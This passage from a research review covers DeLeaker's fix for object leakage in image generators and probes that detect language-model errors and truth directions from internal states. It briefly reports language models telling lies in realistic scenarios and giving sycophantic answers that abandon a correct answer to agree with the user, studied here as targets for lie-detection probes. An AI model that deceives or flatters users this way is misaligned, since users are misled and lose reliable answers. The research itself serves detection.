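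| Method | Better | Unchanged | Worse | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Diffusion | 22% | 5% | 73% | 0.72 |
| RPF | 30% | 17% | 54% | 0.64 |
| 3DIS | 37% | 8% | 55% | 0.76 |
| QwenFLUX | 25% | 16% | 59% | 0.61 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 35% | 35% | 29% | 0.33 |
| Descriptions in the prompt | 47% | 26% | 28% | 0.41 |
| DeLeaker | 56% | 25% | 19% | 0.22 |
| DeLeaker with descriptions | 62% | 16% | 22% | 0.43 |

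DeLeaker improved more images than any alternative and changed them the least. Still, it made almost one in five worse according to the judge.

The human study was smaller, with 60 random prompts, six methods and three raters for each comparison, and it collected 980 responses. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.52 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. They judged that DeLeaker improved 68% of the images and worsened 7%, while descriptions in the prompt improved 61% and worsened 24%. With about 60 images per method, the difference in how many images improved could be due to chance, but the difference in how many got worse is much clearer.

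The automatic judge was harsher on DeLeaker, rating 23% of its images in the human study as worse. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately (0.43) with those of the human raters. Ventura and colleagues note that the two usually agree on whether an image improved but often disagree on how much.

On SANA, DeLeaker removed leakage about as well as the added descriptions did. Each improved 64% of the images, while DeLeaker made 19% worse and the descriptions 16%. Combining the two improved 79%. DeLeaker preserved the original image much better, with an LPIPS of 0.35 against 0.70 for the descriptions. Describing each animal in the prompt may be enough for a user who doesn't need to keep a particular image.

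DeLeaker did less well on images with three animals, improving 52% of them and worsening 28%, compared with 66% and 24% for images with three kinds of fruit or vegetables. Ventura and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to missing animals, because the method cannot separate an animal that never had a region of its own.

### Which changes matter

Ventura and colleagues also tested the parts of DeLeaker separately. The complete method produced a major improvement in 46.1% of the images. The table shows how that share changed across the tests.

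| Version of DeLeaker | Major improvement |
|---|---|
| Complete | 46.1% |
| Without stronger links to an object's own words | 25.0% |
| Without blocking the other object's words | 43.0% |
| Without blocking links between image regions | 46.3% |
| Only stronger links to an object's own words | 41.6% |
| Only blocking the other object's words | 25.1% |
| Only blocking links between image regions | 11.9% |

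Most of the benefit comes from strengthening the link between each object and its own words. Blocking attention between the image regions adds almost no benefit when the other changes are in place. The researchers also tried blocking attention between the two objects' words inside the diffusion model, which lowered the share to 41.8%.

They conclude that leakage comes mainly from faulty alignment between text and image. The results show which corrections work, but a correction can work without addressing the original cause. Blocking attention between words in the diffusion model also cannot undo any mixing that happened earlier in the encoder, so the failure of that correction does not rule out the encoder as a source of leakage.

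### Repair rates and ordinary prompts

Every image in SLIM already shows leakage, so the results measure how often DeLeaker repairs a faulty image, not how often image generators make this error. The selection process gives a rough estimate of the error rate for difficult prompts. The researchers started with 4,000 images from prompts designed to cause leakage, and people confirmed it in about 28%. The true share may be higher, because people checked only the images that an automatic filter had flagged. Ordinary prompts rarely combine such similar things, so they probably produce leakage less often.

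Starting from faulty images also makes improvement easier, because a new image from the same prompt with different starting noise might have no leakage. The comparison doesn't include this option. DeLeaker's low LPIPS suggests that it does more than generate a new image by chance, but a test with different starting noise would show how much of the improvement is due to the method.

DeLeaker's effect on images without leakage is mostly unknown. The paper shows five examples, such as a lion with a penguin, and the changes are negligible. But the objects in each pair are so different that the method has little to separate. A more useful test would include similar animals that the model had already drawn correctly, because DeLeaker could harm those images.

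Ventura and colleagues also argue that complex prompts cause stronger leakage, because DeLeaker improved 66% of the images with an interaction and a style but only 42% of those with simple pairs. The higher rate could equally mean that the errors were easier to fix. People also confirmed leakage less often in the images from complex prompts (25%) than in those with simple pairs (33%).

### How much context the image model needs

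If context in the encoder can distort a word, one option is to remove that context. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how well image generators work without it. They replaced each token's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences that had the same word at the same position. The averaged vector retains the word and its position but nothing about the rest of the prompt.

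On GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours, numbers and positions, Stable Diffusion 3's score fell only from 66.0 to 63.9, and FLUX.1 Schnell's barely changed (70.4 and 70.7). The models could still distinguish "a white box on a black box" from the reverse. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that the image model itself uses word order to determine how the words relate.

The conclusion holds better for some models than for others. The score of FLUX.2 Klein, a newer model, fell from 82.3 to 71.3, and from 92.7 to 58.9 on prompts with two objects. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, which use an older type of network called a U-Net, failed almost completely. Even for the newer models, an automatic judge preferred pictures from the normal encoding more often than those from the averaged one in all nine combinations of model and prompt set.

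The findings are compatible with *Follow the Flow*. FLUX may not need the context in a word's vector, but it can still use it when it is present, and so draw a baseball bat. FLUX.1 works well without context, which also helps explain why replacing a misread word with a clean version does so little damage. If the image model has to determine which features belong to which object, it can confuse a cow with a horse even when the encoder has kept them separate.

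Spingarn and colleagues did not test whether their averaged vectors reduce leakage. Averaging would remove the influence of "baseball stadium" on "bats", but it could also blend the word's two meanings. Encoding "bats fly" separately avoids this problem, because the verb shows that "bats" means the animal.

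## Detecting a language model's errors from its internal states

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues use classifiers called probes to detect hallucinations. They count any error a language model generates as a hallucination, including arithmetic mistakes and biased guesses as well as invented facts.

### Training a probe on the exact answer

The researchers give the model a question and let it answer freely. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, it might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continue. They generally label a response correct if the right answer appears before any wrong one, and they leave out refusals.

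They then locate the exact answer tokens. Changing these tokens, which spell "Hartford" in this example, would change whether the answer is correct. If the model answers an open question correctly, they find the tokens by searching its response for the correct answer. This search doesn't work for wrong answers, so they use Mistral-7b-instruct to extract the short answer from the long one.

The last exact answer token has a vector h at each layer. A linear probe turns the vector from one layer into a probability:

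P(correct) = σ(w·h + b).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fit w and b to the labelled answers without changing the language model. They choose the layer using separate validation data, and middle to later layers usually work best.

They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. These were small models even in 2024, so the results describe models of that time. The ten datasets cover several skills:

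- **Facts:** TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about who played which film role.
- **Answers from a supplied text:** Natural Questions and a second version of HotpotQA.
- **Common sense and language:** Winobias and Winogrande, which ask what a pronoun refers to, and MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- **Other tasks:** arithmetic word problems (Math) and the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB).

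### How well the probe detects errors

The paper measures detection by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, while a value near 0 means the detector ranks the answers in reverse.

The table shows the AUC for Mistral-7b-instruct. The last two rows show methods that need no probe. One uses the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, and the other uses the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked to judge its own answer.

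| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Lowest logit | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Model's own judgement | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Earlier studies often probed the last token, but probing the exact answer instead improves error detection considerably. The signal is already fairly strong at the end of the question, before the model has generated anything. At that point it can only indicate how likely the model is to answer correctly.

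The probe's advantage over output probabilities is smaller in the base models, and it disappears on TriviaQA. On that dataset, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens scored 0.85 for base Mistral, against 0.84 for the probe, and both methods scored 0.82 for base Llama 3.

The researchers locate right and wrong answers by different methods, which could also help the probe if the extracted spans tend to end on different kinds of token. This probably does not explain the whole gain, because the exact answer token still improves the AUC by 0.10 on Winobias, where the researchers use simple rules to locate the small set of possible answers.

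### Transfer between tasks

To see whether the signal is general, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Most had an AUC above 0.5, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers subtracted the AUC of the lowest-logit method. Probes still transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as the three sets of factual questions. They also transferred from TriviaQA to Math but less well in the other direction, which the paper leaves unexplained.

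Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". Their comparison of probes with logits is convincing for practical use, because a probe that does no better than the logits on a new task is not worth training. It is weaker evidence about how the model works. Two detectors with the same AUC can catch different errors, so a probe could pick up a general truth signal and still score no higher than the logits.

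### The case for a shared truth direction

Other researchers have found a single direction in the space of internal representations that separates true from false statements on many topics. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied LLaMA-2 models as they processed simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They computed the direction as

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

the mean vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on the meanings of Spanish words.

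They also tested whether adding θ to the model's representation of a false statement would make the model label it true. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labels the false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it does a true one. With a direction learned from statements about cities, the effect on statements about Spanish words in the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.85, and subtracting θ from true statements gave 0.97.

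θ might track how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on likely and unlikely text that was neither true nor false. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as negated ones, so the model encodes more than plausibility. The intervention results are less clear, because the direction learned from likely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. The Spanish statements were a poor test of whether θ tracks truth or probability, since the two were closely correlated there (r = 0.95).

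Earlier probes failed on negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains these failures with two directions in a model's internal states. One separates true from false statements in general, while the other also separates them but reverses when the statement contains a word such as "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions and fails on negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement isolates the general direction. The resulting probe was 93.8% accurate on lies that a model generated in 52 realistic scenarios, although its training data contained only simple statements. In an online discussion of the paper, Bürger acknowledged that the general direction could still be a combination of other features.

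A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4, but on negated facts their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both simple and negated facts. Orgad and colleagues scored each probe by the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, which counts such reversals as successful transfer, so reversed signals can't explain their low transfer scores.

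Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks studied. Marks and Tegmark exclude question answering, which makes up much of the work by Orgad and colleagues. A model may not use the same mechanism when it labels a given statement as when it makes a mistake while solving an arithmetic problem.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that language models have both general and specific directions for truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including scientific facts, logic and fiction. They failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with the user (AUC of about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each of them. Poor transfer between two tasks therefore does not rule out a shared direction, because a probe trained on one task may not find it.

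Ying and colleagues could predict transfer from the similarity of two probes' weights, w₁ and w₂:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the cosine of the angle between the probes, adjusted to give little weight to dimensions in which the data barely vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The steering experiments support the emphasis on specific skills. Moving the model's representations along a task-specific direction increased its confidence in correct answers, while moving them along the general direction slightly reduced performance, so a general truth signal may exist without contributing much to the answer.

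A general direction could also arise from ordinary training on text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced one in a one-layer model. In their data, true statements tended to appear together, and so did false ones, so recognising whether a text was true or false helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

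### Types of error

A model can also make different kinds of errors on the same task. Orgad and colleagues generated 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions into types by the pattern of answers. They then trained a probe for each type, using the representations of the model's most likely answer.

| Type | Pattern in the 30 answers | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|---|
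| Refuses to answer | No answer in at least half | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | Right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | One right and one wrong, about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The error types can overlap, and together they cover 96% of Mistral-7b-instruct's errors on TriviaQA. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the right answer, "Blaenavon", once when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. Its answers split evenly between Q, the right answer, and X when it was asked which letter appears in no US state's name.

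The probes are good at recognising questions on which the model's answers vary widely, but poor at recognising errors the model makes consistently. This limits their practical value, because a user can discover varying answers by asking again, while a repeated error looks like a reliable answer.

### Choosing among 30 answers

The researchers also used the error-detection probe to score all 30 answers and selected the one with the highest score. The table compares Mistral-7b-instruct's accuracy on TriviaQA using this method, the most likely answer (greedy decoding) and a majority vote.

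| Questions | Greedy | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly correct | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| Two competing answers | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| Many answers, at least one correct | 23% | 38% | 56% |

In the last three rows, the probe gains 33 to 46 points over greedy decoding. The paper describes gains of 30 to 40 points in some cases. Its text attributes one of these gains to questions where the model gave many answers and none were correct, but choosing among wrong answers cannot help. The paper's detailed results show that gain on questions where at least one answer was correct.

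The overall gain is much smaller, partly because the probe does ten points worse than a majority vote on questions the model mostly answers correctly. A user cannot pick the better method for each question, since assigning a question to most of the categories requires knowing the right answer. Results also vary by model and task. For base Mistral, the probe raised accuracy on Math from 25% to 60% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 63% to 62%. Orgad and colleagues present the selection as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors.

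The result is useful as a diagnosis because it shows that the model's internal states contain some information about which answer is right. All 30 answers respond to the same question, so the probe cannot succeed just by detecting that a question is hard. It also doesn't simply choose the most frequent answer, since it picked "Blaenavon" over the more frequent "Caerleon". Similarly, earlier layers of a text encoder can produce a correct picture when the last layer fails.

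### Hidden knowledge

A probe could detect a wrong answer because the model is uncertain, even if the model has no information about the right one, so whether the model "knows" the answer depends on what "know" means. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) measured how differently LLaMA-2's final hidden state changed after a correct answer and an invented one. They found a link between this difference and uncertainty. Prompts that expressed confidence or doubt in the model's expertise made the difference larger or smaller, depending on which answer they accompanied.

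Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, a group that includes Orgad and Belinkov, therefore use a stricter test. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and compute

K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs.

They calculate K from a probe's scores and from scores available outside the model, such as the probability of each answer. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe's K is higher than that of every external method by a significant margin.

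One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. K was 0.375 based on these probabilities. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones, so its K was 1.

Gekhman and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external method, with the gap ranging from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, including a probability below 1%, the share was 7.2%.

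This is better evidence of factual knowledge than classifying single answers, because uncertainty alone would not put the right name above every alternative. The study covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of fact: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The knowledge was also hard to use. Using the probe to select from the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing would have raised it to 32.0%.

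In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues studied newer models without access to their internal states. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text that precedes each fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually completed it correctly or answered a direct question about it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions, two of which reversed the fact. For example, a model may name the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club.

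GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as recalled only after success on all four questions. Even so, Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may draw out knowledge that seems accessible only through internal states. If so, hidden knowledge may often be a recall problem that extra reasoning can partly solve.

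### Whether the model uses the information

A probe shows that information is available in a model's internal states, but the model may not use it. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with vision-language models in *What do your logits know?* They asked the models whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. Probes could also recover the number and colours of the other objects from the internal states almost perfectly, though the question was not about them.

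The information may not be specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes that predict a model's errors from its own states with probes that use another model's states. The two can perform similarly because models often fail on the same questions. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states gave better predictions for factual tasks but not for mathematics. A high AUC on Math before the answer begins may therefore depend more on information about the problem than on information specific to the model.

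Researchers can show that a model uses the information only by changing its internal states and observing the output. Orgad and colleagues did not do this with their probes. They suggest only that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran such a test on the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues, using Gemma 2 9B with instructions to answer falsely. They split the model's representations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector with a small number of active features. They ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

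Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On data not used for the ranking, the difference was smaller: removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only ones changed 8.5%.

The changes also did not make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", but did not improve accuracy.
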